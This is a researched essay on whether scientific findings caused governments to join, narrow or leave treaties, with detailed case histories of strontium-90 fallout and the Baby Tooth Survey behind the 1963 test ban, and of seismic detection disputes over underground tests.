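# When scientific evidence has moved states toward or away from treaties

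## How scientific evidence can move a government on a treaty

Since the 1950s governments have negotiated treaties on nuclear tests, biological weapons, missile defence, whaling, acid rain, the ozone layer and long-lived industrial chemicals, and scientific findings played some part in each debate. Some governments joined a treaty after new findings, while others refused, accepted only part of what the findings seemed to call for, or later left. Since 2023 the question of whether evidence can move governments has come up again over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). It is usually easy to establish what scientists found and what governments did, but much harder to tell whether the finding caused the decision, because governments are also responding to crises, elections, lobbying and the moves of rival states.

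### How a treaty binds a state, and how a state gets out

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which is separate from the later Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, contains most of the rules for making and ending treaties. Negotiators first agree on a text. An international conference can adopt it by a two-thirds vote, unless the states choose another rule by the same majority. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state to the treaty.

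Signature usually follows. Some routine treaties bind a state as soon as it signs, but signing a weightier one only shows that the government intends to proceed. Signing does oblige the state not to act in ways that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. The state is bound by the treaty itself when it ratifies. Ratification can mean domestic approval of a signed treaty, but strictly it is the international act of declaring consent, as the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains. The guide adds that the time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. The treaty then takes effect under its own terms, commonly once a set number of states have ratified it. Governments moved quickly on the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They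 signed it on 5 August and it took effect on 10 October, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

Different people decide at each of these steps, so a finding may persuade the diplomats who draft a treaty but not the legislature that has to approve it. A government can also join on narrower terms by attaching a reservation, which excludes or alters certain provisions for that state. The treaty must allow the reservation, and the reservation must be compatible with the treaty's purpose.

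Many environmental treaties come in two stages. A framework convention sets aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later treaties called protocols. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, added binding cuts to the ozone convention of 1985, which had none. This lets a government commit to a process while the evidence is weak and negotiate the numbers when better evidence arrives. Governments can also act before the science is complete by agreeing to a moratorium, which halts an activity, in principle temporarily.

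A state may leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the text doesn't mention leaving, a state has no right to do so unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies one. In those cases it must give at least twelve months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement, though most let a single state withdraw. Under several arms treaties, a party may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests; the Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice. A party to the Paris Agreement on climate change needs no reason to leave, but it must wait until three years after the agreement enters into force and then give a year's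 notice. A government can therefore cite new science when it leaves a treaty, but it seldom has to. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush cited terrorists, hostile smaller states and the end of the Soviet Union.

Two general rules give new facts some legal force, though not much. A state may disown its consent if it was mistaken about a fact that was an essential basis for joining. It loses this argument if the circumstances put it on notice of a possible error, as openly uncertain science would seem to do. A state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. A discovery that a hazard was always smaller than people believed fits this rule badly, because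 it changes what people know about the circumstances, not the circumstances themselves. A government that has changed its mind about the science will usually find it easier to use the treaty's exit clause.

### What a government weighs

Leaving the law aside, a government deciding whether to join a treaty has roughly three things to weigh: how much it would lose if the problem continues (its vulnerability), what it would cost to stop or reduce the harmful activity (its abatement cost), and whether the other parties will comply. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) explains environmental diplomacy using only vulnerability and abatement cost. For weapons, abatement cost includes any military advantage the state gives up, and trust matters much more.

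As a rough rule, a state gains from joining a treaty when pL is greater than C, where L is the loss it avoids if the treaty works, p is the chance that the other states comply, and C is the cost of its own compliance. The rule is rough partly because a state that cleans up its own factories gains something even if its neighbours don't comply. Scientific evidence can change any of the three terms.

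Evidence of harm, meaning findings that an activity injures people or nature, changes L by changing the perceived risk. West Germany reversed its position on acid rain in the early 1980s when its people learned how badly their own forests had suffered. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta point out that a state's sense of its own vulnerability can change even when the environment does not. Evidence of harm alone may not be enough. Governments also want attribution, a demonstration of what caused the harm, before they pay to remove the cause.

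Evidence that a weapon or activity does not do what a state wants it for reduces what the state expects to lose by giving it up. American physicists argued in the late 1960s that cheap decoys would defeat a missile-defence system, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such systems.

Evidence of detectability concerns whether anyone could notice a breach, and it changes p. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that leaving underground explosions out of the 1963 test ban removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Soviet leadership.

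Each kind of evidence can also push a government away from a treaty. Scientists may find that the harm is smaller than they feared, that the weapon works after all, or that a country could violate the treaty without being detected.

Detectability needs a closer look, because its effect is less obvious than that of the other two. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled a deal between one state that might arm in secret and another that watches from outside, without inspectors. Such a deal is possible only if

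δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A round of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. W is what a newly armed state could expect from a conflict, V is what it gets if the other side catches and punishes it, and δ scales down future gains relative to present ones. On the left, S is the total gain from the deal, which spares both sides an arms race or a war, so it is the most a cheat can lose. The cheat loses it if the arming succeeds, because everyone then knows, or if the watcher detects arming that has not yet succeeded, which it does with probability τ. A better seismometer or satellite raises τ and can make a previously impossible deal possible, while a discovery that states can muffle their tests lowers τ.

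If a state's weapons can't be monitored well enough from outside, it can let inspectors in. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off between transparency and security, more than distrust itself, explains why states so seldom limit their arms. They found that most Cold War agreements covered weapons each side could monitor on its own, and that the most successful naval limits between the world wars covered large warships, which spies could count. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) extends the point to small satellites and AI, arguing that technology that makes treaties easier to monitor can also make spying more effective, in which case agreement may not become easier. So evidence that breaches can be detected helps most when they can be detected from a distance.

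### Why the order of events proves little

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, Castle Bravo, spread far more fallout than its designers had predicted. Protests followed around the world, and in 1963 three nuclear powers banned tests above ground. Evidence that these events happened in this order is not evidence that the test caused the ban, though readers could naturally infer that from a National Park Service exhibit panel that tells the story this way. The political scientist James Mahoney separates three claims that such a story combines: that one event took place, that another took place later, and that the first caused the second.

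When a treaty follows a scientific finding, the finding may not have caused it. Something else may have happened in between, or governments may have already wanted the treaty and used the finding as a respectable reason for it. Sometimes politics even leads to the science. In 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, which put Washington under heavy pressure, and the American, British and Soviet leaders then agreed to sponsor a conference of experts on detecting tests, according to the National Security Archive. An account that began with the experts' report would partly reverse cause and effect. Statistical patterns can be misread in the same way. Haas, Mitchell and Gonçalves, in *Advanced scholarship*, cite research showing that environmental regimes with organised scientific involvement (networks of advisers that political scientists call epistemic communities)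 produce more comprehensive commitments than regimes without it. The scientists may be the reason, or governments may organise scientific advice where they already intend to act. Histories of treaties also rarely include findings that no treaty followed, which biases the cases people remember.

A finding influenced a government if, without it, the government would have decided differently, later, or on narrower terms. Nobody can rerun history to check this, so political scientists use process tracing, a close study of the evidence within a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts that evidence by how much it can prove. A true explanation has to pass a hoop test, so failing one rules an explanation out, but passing one doesn't rule out its rivals. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, while failing one only weakens it somewhat. Four tests of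 influence suit the treaty cases, and they differ in strength in the same way.

Timing is a hoop test, meaning that it can disprove a claim of influence but cannot prove one. A finding can have influenced a decision only if it reached the decision-makers beforehand, so it is not enough that it was published before the treaty was signed. A long gap between the finding and the decision makes influence less likely but does not rule it out, since evidence can help build a movement or a negotiation that takes years to finish.

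Documents that decision-makers wrote at the time can be nearly conclusive evidence, but only if they are the right sort. *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the parties to the 1963 ban as giving "an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances" as one shared goal. This shows that they were willing to cite fallout as a reason in public. A private memorandum in which an official changes position because of a measurement would be much stronger evidence, and a memoir written twenty years later would be somewhat weaker.

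Causes other than scientific evidence may also explain why a government moved on a treaty. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 came between Castle Bravo and the test ban, and the History channel's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* credits it with giving the talks a major impetus. For the ozone layer, the rival cause is economic: Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that falling abatement costs made countries readier to accept stricter rules. They also report an interview study of climate policy in which leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for emission cuts out of personal conviction, regardless of the scientific evidence of harm. But finding a rival cause does not show that the evidence had no effect. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier endorses later work by Sherry Zaks, who showed that competing explanations need not exclude each other. Fear of nuclear war and fear of fallout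 could both have contributed to the test ban, so the useful question is what each of them added.

Another useful comparison is between states that saw the same evidence but had different interests. If they all moved in the same direction, the evidence probably had some influence of its own. If they split according to what each stood to gain, the evidence did not settle the matter, though it may still have shown each government where its interest lay. States split this way in the early test-ban talks. The encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* quotes the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, writing to President Eisenhower in 1956 that science could already detect any explosion, from which Moscow concluded that a ban needed no international controls. The Western powers had the same physics available to them but insisted on controls. The reverse comparison is even more informative.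 It follows a single state whose costs stay much the same but whose policy changes once it learns of damage at home. West Germany's turn on acid rain seems to be such a case, which is why scholars pay it so much attention.

Collier warns against treating these categories of test rigidly, because how much a document or a date can prove depends on what the investigator already knows about the case. The last column of the table below therefore records only what happened next, not what caused it.

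| Subject | Finding | Date of finding | Kind of evidence | Decision that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Fallout far above prediction | 1954 | Harm | Ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, 1963 |
| Underground nuclear tests | Experts' assessment of how well instruments could detect tests | 1958 | Detectability | Negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 ban |
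| Biological weapons | American reviews doubting their military value | Late 1960s | Uselessness | US renunciation, 1969; Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| Missile defence | Physicists' case that decoys would defeat it | Late 1960s | Uselessness | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972; US withdrawal, 2002 |
| Whaling | Counts and estimates showing depleted stocks | 1960s and 1970s | Harm | Moratorium on commercial whaling, 1982 |
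| Acid rain | Sulphur crossing borders; damage to West German forests | 1967; early 1980s | Harm | West German reversal; sulphur protocols, 1985 and 1994 |
| Nuclear winter | Models of smoke from burning cities cooling the climate | 1982–1983 | Harm | No treaty specifically on these grounds |
| Ozone layer | Theory of ozone loss from CFCs; Antarctic ozone hole | 1974; 1985 | Harm | Montreal Protocol, 1987, with tighter limits in 1990 |
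| Arctic contamination | Industrial chemicals in the bodies of Arctic peoples | Late 1980s | Harm | Stockholm Convention, 2001 |
| Frontier AI | Tests and incidents bearing on dangerous abilities and loss of control | 2023–2026 | Mainly harm | Joint statements and domestic rules; no treaty limiting frontier AI |

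## Radioactive fallout and the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, 1954–1963

The Castle Bravo test at Bikini, on 1 March 1954 local time, had a yield of 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Debris fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Uterik. Radiation certainly played a role in the death of one of the boat's crew, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that more than seven dozen people on the atolls received doses comparable to those of Japanese bomb survivors.

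Few scientists doubted that doses like these were dangerous. Between the Bravo test and the 1963 treaty, the argument was mostly about the much smaller doses that hundreds of tests were giving to people all over the world.

### From a hydrogen bomb to a child's bones

Uranium fission produces more than two hundred radioactive isotopes. Animal experiments during the Second World War had already identified strontium-90 as the worst long-term hazard among them (de Chadarevian 2024, *Collecting data on a global scale*). A hydrogen bomb throws it into the stratosphere, where winds carry it around the globe. It drifts down over months and years, and rain washes it out of the lower air onto pasture. Cows eat the grass and pass some of the strontium into their milk. Strontium behaves much like calcium, so a child who drinks the milk builds some of the strontium into growing bones and teeth. There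 it gives off beta particles, which can reach the marrow where the body makes blood cells, so people particularly feared leukaemia and bone cancer.

Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, so it loses only about a fifth of its radioactivity in ten years. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days and falls to a thousandth of its starting level in eighty days. Caesium-137 lasts about as long as strontium-90, but the body excretes it quickly, whereas strontium stays in bone. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, cites a turnover of less than 8 per cent a year in the spine and none in teeth. If strontium-90 atoms stay in a body for 70 years, about four-fifths of them decay there. For plutonium-239, the share is only about 0.2 per cent because its half-life is 24,000 years.

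### Bones, milk and 300,000 teeth

The first attempt to measure strontium-90 worldwide was secret. In 1953 the US Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for American nuclear tests, began Project Sunshine with the RAND Corporation and the chemist Willard Libby. The Commission wanted to know how many bombs could go off before fallout endangered human life. Its researchers gathered soil, plants and more than 1,500 human samples, many of them from dead children whose parents had not consented. They reported strontium-90 in "sunshine units", each equal to one picocurie (about two atomic decays a minute) per gram of calcium. The levels were fairly uniform from place to place. But the sampling was haphazard because the collectors relied on American diplomatic and military posts and had to hide their purpose.

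After Bravo the Commission felt compelled to start publishing these data, and much of the material went to the United Nations. The General Assembly had set up a scientific committee on radiation in 1955, with members from fifteen countries. De Chadarevian makes clear that the committee had political origins, as a way to deflect India and other non-aligned states that wanted an immediate end to testing. The nuclear powers also insisted that governments, not scientific unions, should choose the scientists. American and British material made up 53 per cent of what the committee examined for its first report, in 1958, and strongly shaped the report. By the second report, in 1962, members from countries that received fallout but did no testing had more influence. The committee gave a much more alarming picture and called for a "final cessation of nuclear tests".

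Bones were the best indicator of how much strontium-90 people had absorbed, but autopsies supplied too few of them and too irregularly, as The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) explains. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal *Nature* that health agencies collect milk teeth instead. Researchers had already collected some teeth in the summer of 1954, and *Sr-90 in Human Teeth*, a table of early measurements, includes them. Kalckar wanted thousands of measurements in many countries. The crown of a milk tooth takes up strontium while it forms, before birth and in infancy, and then keeps it, so each tooth records one child's intake during a known period. Children lose their first teeth at about seven, so the teeth they were shedding in 1958 had formed before most of the hydrogen bomb tests, and anyone who wanted a baseline had to start collecting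 soon.

Scientists and residents of St. Louis, Missouri, founded the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information in spring 1958. In December, after a federal survey of five cities had found the most strontium-90 in St. Louis milk, the committee began the Baby Tooth Survey. Parents filled in a form with the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived during pregnancy, where the child had lived in its first year, and whether it had drunk breast milk or formula. Staff sorted the teeth by type, birth date and feeding, crushed each batch, and had a laboratory measure the strontium-90. Each donor got a button with the words "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The survey had collected more than 300,000 teeth by the time it ended in the early 1970s. The US Public Health Service paid for much of the laboratory work, although the research created difficulties for another part of the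 federal government.

Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published the first results in the journal *Science* in November 1961, under the title *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*. Her main conclusion, from 20,439 teeth, was about method. Teeth and bones that formed in the same surroundings contained strontium and calcium in the same ratio, so teeth could stand in for bones. Harold Rosenthal, the chemist who measured the teeth, later worked out how the strontium in a front tooth depends on the strontium in milk:

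strontium in tooth = (0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 1.0 × 0.8) × strontium in milk

The first product covers the 32 per cent of the crown that forms before birth. The mother's diet contains about 1.6 times as much strontium per gram of calcium as milk does, and only 18 per cent of that ratio carries over to the fetus. The second product covers the 68 per cent that forms in infancy, when a bottle-fed baby lives on milk and takes in strontium almost as readily as calcium. The sum in the bracket is about 0.64, close to the 0.63 that Rosenthal reports.

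Popular accounts of the survey say that strontium-90 in children's teeth "tripled" or rose "50 times". Both figures have a basis, but they compare different groups of children.

| Claim | Births compared | Original publication | Available by July 1963? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripled | Late 1951 and late 1954 | Louise Reiss, 1961 | Yes |
| Rose sevenfold | 1951 and 1957 | Rosenthal, 1963 | Possibly |
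| Rose 50 times (20 to 80 times) | 1950 and 1963 | Rosenthal, 1969 | No |

Alvarez and Mangano trace the first figure to bottle-fed children's front teeth, in which strontium-90 rose from 0.188 to 0.588 picocuries per gram of calcium. The popular "50 times" figure appears in *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) and fits Rosenthal's own later data. The front teeth of children born in late 1963 and early 1964 averaged 10.6, which is 56 times the value for late 1951. But those children did not begin to lose their teeth until the late 1960s, so nobody could have shown Kennedy the figure. The Missouri Encyclopedia gives a third figure, a thirtyfold rise that the survey supposedly announced in 1963. That can't have come from published tooth data either, because the St. Louis analyses in print by then covered births from 1949 to 1957, according to Rytomaa's *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth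 Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963*. It may have been a projection from strontium-90 levels in milk.

The multiples are unreliable anyway, because teeth contained almost no strontium-90 before 1950, and dividing by such a small number gives a large and unstable result.

### What the Commission told the public

The Atomic Energy Commission ran the tests and measured their effects. It publicly denied that the tests harmed anyone's health and attacked critics who said otherwise, though its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. Alvarez and Mangano quote a private briefing from November 1954, in which John Bugher, the Commission's director of biology and medicine, told its advisory committee that radioactive iodine from the Castle tests was detectable in thyroid glands all over the United States. He put the average dose at 1 rep (an old unit close to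 one rad) for each of 160 million people. He also said that strontium-90 in New York's milk had increased, and he cautioned against using milk from heavily contaminated areas. Libby continued to play down the danger even as he published the Project Sunshine results.

In a statement to Congress, Blumenthal, Commoner and colleagues (1963), all from the St. Louis committee, showed how the Commission could reassure people without falsifying anything. Its monitors around the Nevada test site measured gamma rays from the ground and compared them with the safety limit for radiation from outside the body. A reading of 0.087 roentgens an hour, twelve hours after a test, was just within that limit. But for a small child who drank milk from a cow grazing there, the same reading implied a dose of 175 to 1,200 rads to the thyroid, which concentrates iodine. The limit for radiation workers was 30 rads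 a year. Blumenthal and colleagues argued that the Commission could have seen this by 1954 from existing theory, and that families could have avoided most of the exposure by switching to powdered milk. They knew of no warning about the milk before the summer of 1962, when Utah health officials kept contaminated milk off the market.

In the fallout debate, a government agency had the most to lose from the evidence and also held most of the data, whereas in later disputes companies fought evidence about their own products.

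### Does a small dose cause cancer?

The harder disagreement was about what low doses do. Everyone accepted that large doses cause cancer. Doctors had given X-ray treatment to children with enlarged thymus glands, for example, and those children later developed thyroid cancer more often than others. One view was that the body can cope with small amounts, so that below some threshold there is no harm. The opposing view was that there is no threshold, and that the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose without ever reaching zero. On that second view:

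expected cases = risk per person per rad × average dose in rads × number of people

Blumenthal and colleagues used a British estimate of 35 thyroid cancers per million people per rad. At Bugher's dose of roughly one rad, each American's added risk from the Castle tests was about 1 in 29,000, which hardly anyone would worry about. Across 160 million people, however, that risk implies an expected 5,600 cancers. Most thyroid cancers are not fatal, but the same arithmetic applies to deaths. If fallout gave everyone on earth a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying of cancer, a figure used here purely for illustration, the expected toll among the roughly three billion people alive in 1960 would be 30,000 deaths. The UN committee's "collective dose", which adds up small doses over the world's population, rests on this kind of multiplication.

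If there is a threshold and everyone is below it, the estimate of 5,600 falls to zero. No measurement available at the time could show which figure was right. Cancers appear ten or twenty years after exposure, a few thousand extra cases would be undetectable among the ordinary ones, and fallout had reached everybody, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Better measurements of strontium in teeth did not help, because they established the dose but not its effects.

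The death toll from fallout is still uncertain. Burr and Montford cite a tentative federal estimate from 2001 that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths. In 2017 the economist Keith Meyers, whose work Alvarez and Mangano describe, estimated 395,000 to 695,000 deaths for the years 1951 to 1973.

Linus Pauling, the chemist and Nobel laureate, took the no-threshold side and used it to argue for an end to nuclear tests. In January 1958 he presented the United Nations with a petition in which more than 9,000 scientists called for an international agreement to stop them. The petition stated that every added amount of radiation harms people now alive and, through inherited mutations, their descendants. The signatures made it much harder for officials to present concern about fallout as the fear of people who did not understand the science, though they were not evidence about thresholds.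 De Chadarevian mentions a passionate talk Pauling gave in St. Louis among the things that moved the tooth survey's founders to act.

### Did the teeth persuade Kennedy?

Alvarez and Mangano argue that the tooth results hastened the test ban, and many historians have given the survey some of the credit. The survey's scientists sent the results to Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who discussed them with Kennedy. In a well-known story from Theodore Sorensen's 1965 biography of Kennedy, an adviser explains that rain brings fallout to the ground. Kennedy asks whether it is in the rain outside, then looks out of the window for several minutes without speaking. The story is a good reason to think that fallout troubled him, but it was recalled after his death and does not concern the tooth survey.

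The dates are stronger evidence against the claim. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on tests above ground in 1959, two years before Reiss published anything, and the United States offered one again in 1961 and 1962. The teeth therefore cannot explain why Washington was willing. Kennedy also resumed atmospheric tests in the spring of 1962, a few months after the *Science* article, when the Soviet Union had already broken the moratorium. The change in 1963 was in the Soviet position. Until late that spring, Khrushchev had rejected any ban that left out underground tests. Eisenhower's earlier pause in testing was announced in August 1958, before the survey had collected any teeth, although the Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably contributed to it.

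Kennedy explained the treaty to the public on 26 July 1963, in his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. He gave four reasons for it: lower tension with the Soviet Union, less fallout, fewer new nuclear states, and a slower arms race that would leave America more secure. On fallout, his second reason, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones and leukaemia in their blood, the diseases people associated with strontium-90, but he mentioned neither strontium nor teeth. He also took a position on how to think about small doses, saying that the numbers might look statistically small but "the loss of even one human life" should concern everyone. Two weeks later, in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, he listed ten considerations. Fallout was third and got two sentences, while most of the others concerned American military strength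 and legal rights.

A private record from January 1963 is more revealing than these public statements. In *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by Gen. Taylor, January 22*, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, summarized what Kennedy told the National Security Council. Kennedy hoped a test ban agreement with the Soviets might keep China from becoming a nuclear power, or at least delay it. If an agreement could do that, it "might be worthwhile", and it would lapse if the Chinese started testing. Taylor's note on the test ban does not mention fallout. It is one officer's summary of one meeting, and he may have recorded mainly what concerned the military. Still, it agrees with what Kennedy said at a news conference that March, when he called a world of 15 to 25 nuclear powers the greatest possible danger.

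The remaining evidence for the teeth's influence on the treaty is congressional testimony. Both Mangano and the later article with Alvarez say that Eric Reiss, a physician and Louise Reiss's husband, testified to the Senate in favour of the treaty, and Mangano adds that he presented the tooth results. Reiss was one of eight signatories of the statement by Blumenthal and colleagues, dated 21 August 1963, which went to a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a body with members from both houses. The statement concerned iodine-131 from the Nevada tests, and the St. Louis committee's journal published it as *Local Fallout*. The group had submitted evidence on worldwide fallout before, but in August it recommended better monitoring and a medical follow-up of the people exposed. The statement also reported that at least seven underground tests had leaked radioactive clouds, which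 was awkward for supporters of a partial ban. Reiss may have testified to other committees that month, but Kennedy had announced the treaty on 26 July and his government had signed it on 5 August, so testimony could only have affected ratification.

Fallout may have mattered more in the Senate. The biologist Barry Commoner, a founder of the St. Louis committee, recalled decades later that parents had flooded the Senate with letters, and that senators were impressed by how well the writers understood strontium-90. Commoner had helped to inform those parents, so he was not a neutral witness. But Kennedy evidently thought the subject would help him. At *The President's News Conference* of 12 September, he urged the Senate to act and appealed to the interests of "our children and children's children". The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September.

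Other causes explain the timing better. The Cuban missile crisis, nine months before the Moscow talks, made both governments keener on an agreement, and afterwards Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year as a political concession, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a background paper by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He was also quarrelling with China and worried about West Germany getting nuclear weapons. Averell Harriman, the US negotiator in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate China as the only country refusing to cooperate on "this highly emotional subject".

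Exempting underground tests from the ban avoided the two sides' dispute over inspections and also meant that neither had to give up much to comply. Kennedy assured the Senate that the United States had more experience of underground testing than any other nation and would continue it. The Joint Chiefs had argued in April that America needed tests "in all environments", and their opposition could have defeated the treaty. They accepted it once the White House had agreed to their conditions on further testing and monitoring.

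Without the Baby Tooth Survey, the treaty would probably still have been concluded in 1963 on much the same terms, but without fallout itself that would have been much less likely. Protest about fallout had made testing a liability for the United States since the mid-1950s. In May 1954, less than three months after Bravo, Eisenhower told his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he considered a moratorium in response. Adlai Stevenson campaigned for a test ban in the 1956 presidential election. Fallout also made the subject "highly emotional", which gave Khrushchev something to use against China. It affected the treaty's text as well. The treaty bans even underground tests if their debris spreads beyond the borders of the state that carries them out, a rule that would be odd in a treaty concerned only with the arms race.

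More than 90 governments had signed by mid-September, and the reference page *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* lists 116 signatories in all. Most of them had no tests to give up. France was already testing and China soon would be, and neither signed. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that at the Moscow talks Khrushchev agreed to drop France from the list of original signatories after Harriman accepted that it was important for France to join later, which it never did. The French government had the same access to the evidence of harm as the American government, and France had a seat on the UN committee that in 1962 called for an end to testing. China had no seat, but the committee's reports were public. France and China stayed out because they would have had to give up more than the United States and the Soviet Union, which had carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and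 1962 alone. France had only recently begun testing, China had not yet started, and testing underground was slower and more expensive. France and China both went on to test in the atmosphere for years.

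## Earthquake science and the missing ban on underground tests, 1958 to today

The 1963 treaty let underground tests continue, although the American, British and Soviet leaders had apparently all favoured banning them too. One large obstacle was the difficulty of detecting them. In January 1959 American diplomats presented new measurements suggesting that a country could hide much larger explosions than experts from both sides had agreed the summer before. The new data moved the American government away from a complete ban, and by April Eisenhower was proposing a narrower treaty. Much of what his advisers inferred from the data later proved wrong.

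### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Debris from a deeply buried bomb does not reach the air, so outsiders must rely on the waves the explosion sends through the ground. The fastest are P waves, pulses of compression that pass through the deep earth much as sound passes through air. Seismologists use the height of these waves to calculate the event's magnitude, on a scale where each extra unit means waves ten times as high.

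According to the State Department's *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, the American network of 1958 could detect almost any underground blast of 10 kilotons or more but could not identify it as nuclear. Thousands of earthquakes a year produce P waves of similar size.

Seismologists then had one accepted way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. Background noise often hides this first movement. A much better method appeared in 1963, too late for the negotiators. Explosions produce only weak surface waves, the waves that spread along the ground. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe a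 comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions, in which most of the earthquakes made surface waves at least five times as large as those from any explosion of similar strength. For events of magnitude 4.5 and above, depth and location at sea are enough to identify 90 per cent as earthquakes, and the rest can be classified by their surface waves.

### What the experts agreed in Geneva

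The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries. The Soviet Union saw the meeting as a formality before a treaty, while the United States wanted to learn whether a treaty was feasible.

The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts around the world. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested ten ships and 160 to 170 posts on land, each post with about ten seismometers. He expected this system to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, and both sides agreed to recommend it.

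That left 20 earthquakes a year by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American one, that might be five-kiloton bombs. Telling which were bombs would require on-site inspections. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. The experts did not resolve this disagreement. They also hardly discussed deliberate evasion, as the physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a ban, complained.

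### Hardtack II and the big hole

In October 1958, just before a moratorium began, the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series, which included several underground explosions. The seismic signals were weaker than the experts had assumed, so inspectors would have to distinguish a five-kiloton explosion from smaller earthquakes, which are far more numerous. American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts in January 1959 that Penney's system would reach its 90 per cent standard only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, testified to Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion.

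Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised the possibility that underground tests could be made even harder to detect. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and drives a strong wave outward. Latter calculated that in a large enough cavity the pressure on the walls would be so low that the rock would spring back without permanent damage. This effect, called decoupling, might make the wave up to 300 times weaker. At that limit, a 300-kiloton bomb would look like a one-kiloton bomb. The State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* concluded that the "large hole" required a re-examination of the control system.

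A panel of American scientists under Lloyd Berkner was less pessimistic in March 1959. It put the probable reduction at about tenfold. It also thought that unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions could identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events, but such a network would require far more equipment on Soviet soil. On 13 April Eisenhower proposed banning only tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres.

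This is good evidence that the data influenced Eisenhower, because they reached him before he decided and led him away from something he wanted. But the data could not settle how much certainty was enough, and the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had opposed a ban before anyone saw the Hardtack results.

Soviet scientists reached the opposite conclusion from the same explosions. At technical talks in late 1959, the Americans fitted the data with one formula and the Soviets with another, where M is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons:

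American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

The Americans put a one-kiloton bomb at magnitude 3.65 and the Soviets put it at 4.2. The Americans therefore counted 25,000 earthquakes a year above that size, while the Soviets, in their final report, counted 3,000. Much of the difference came from which readings each side included. The Soviets left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the structure of the earth weakens P waves, and the Americans insisted on using every station. A formula for Nevada published in 1981 gives a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the American and Soviet values. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, though the records contain no proof that either side was arguing in bad faith. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test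 ban, helped Latter present the decoupling theory, which makes it hard to dismiss the theory as a political invention.

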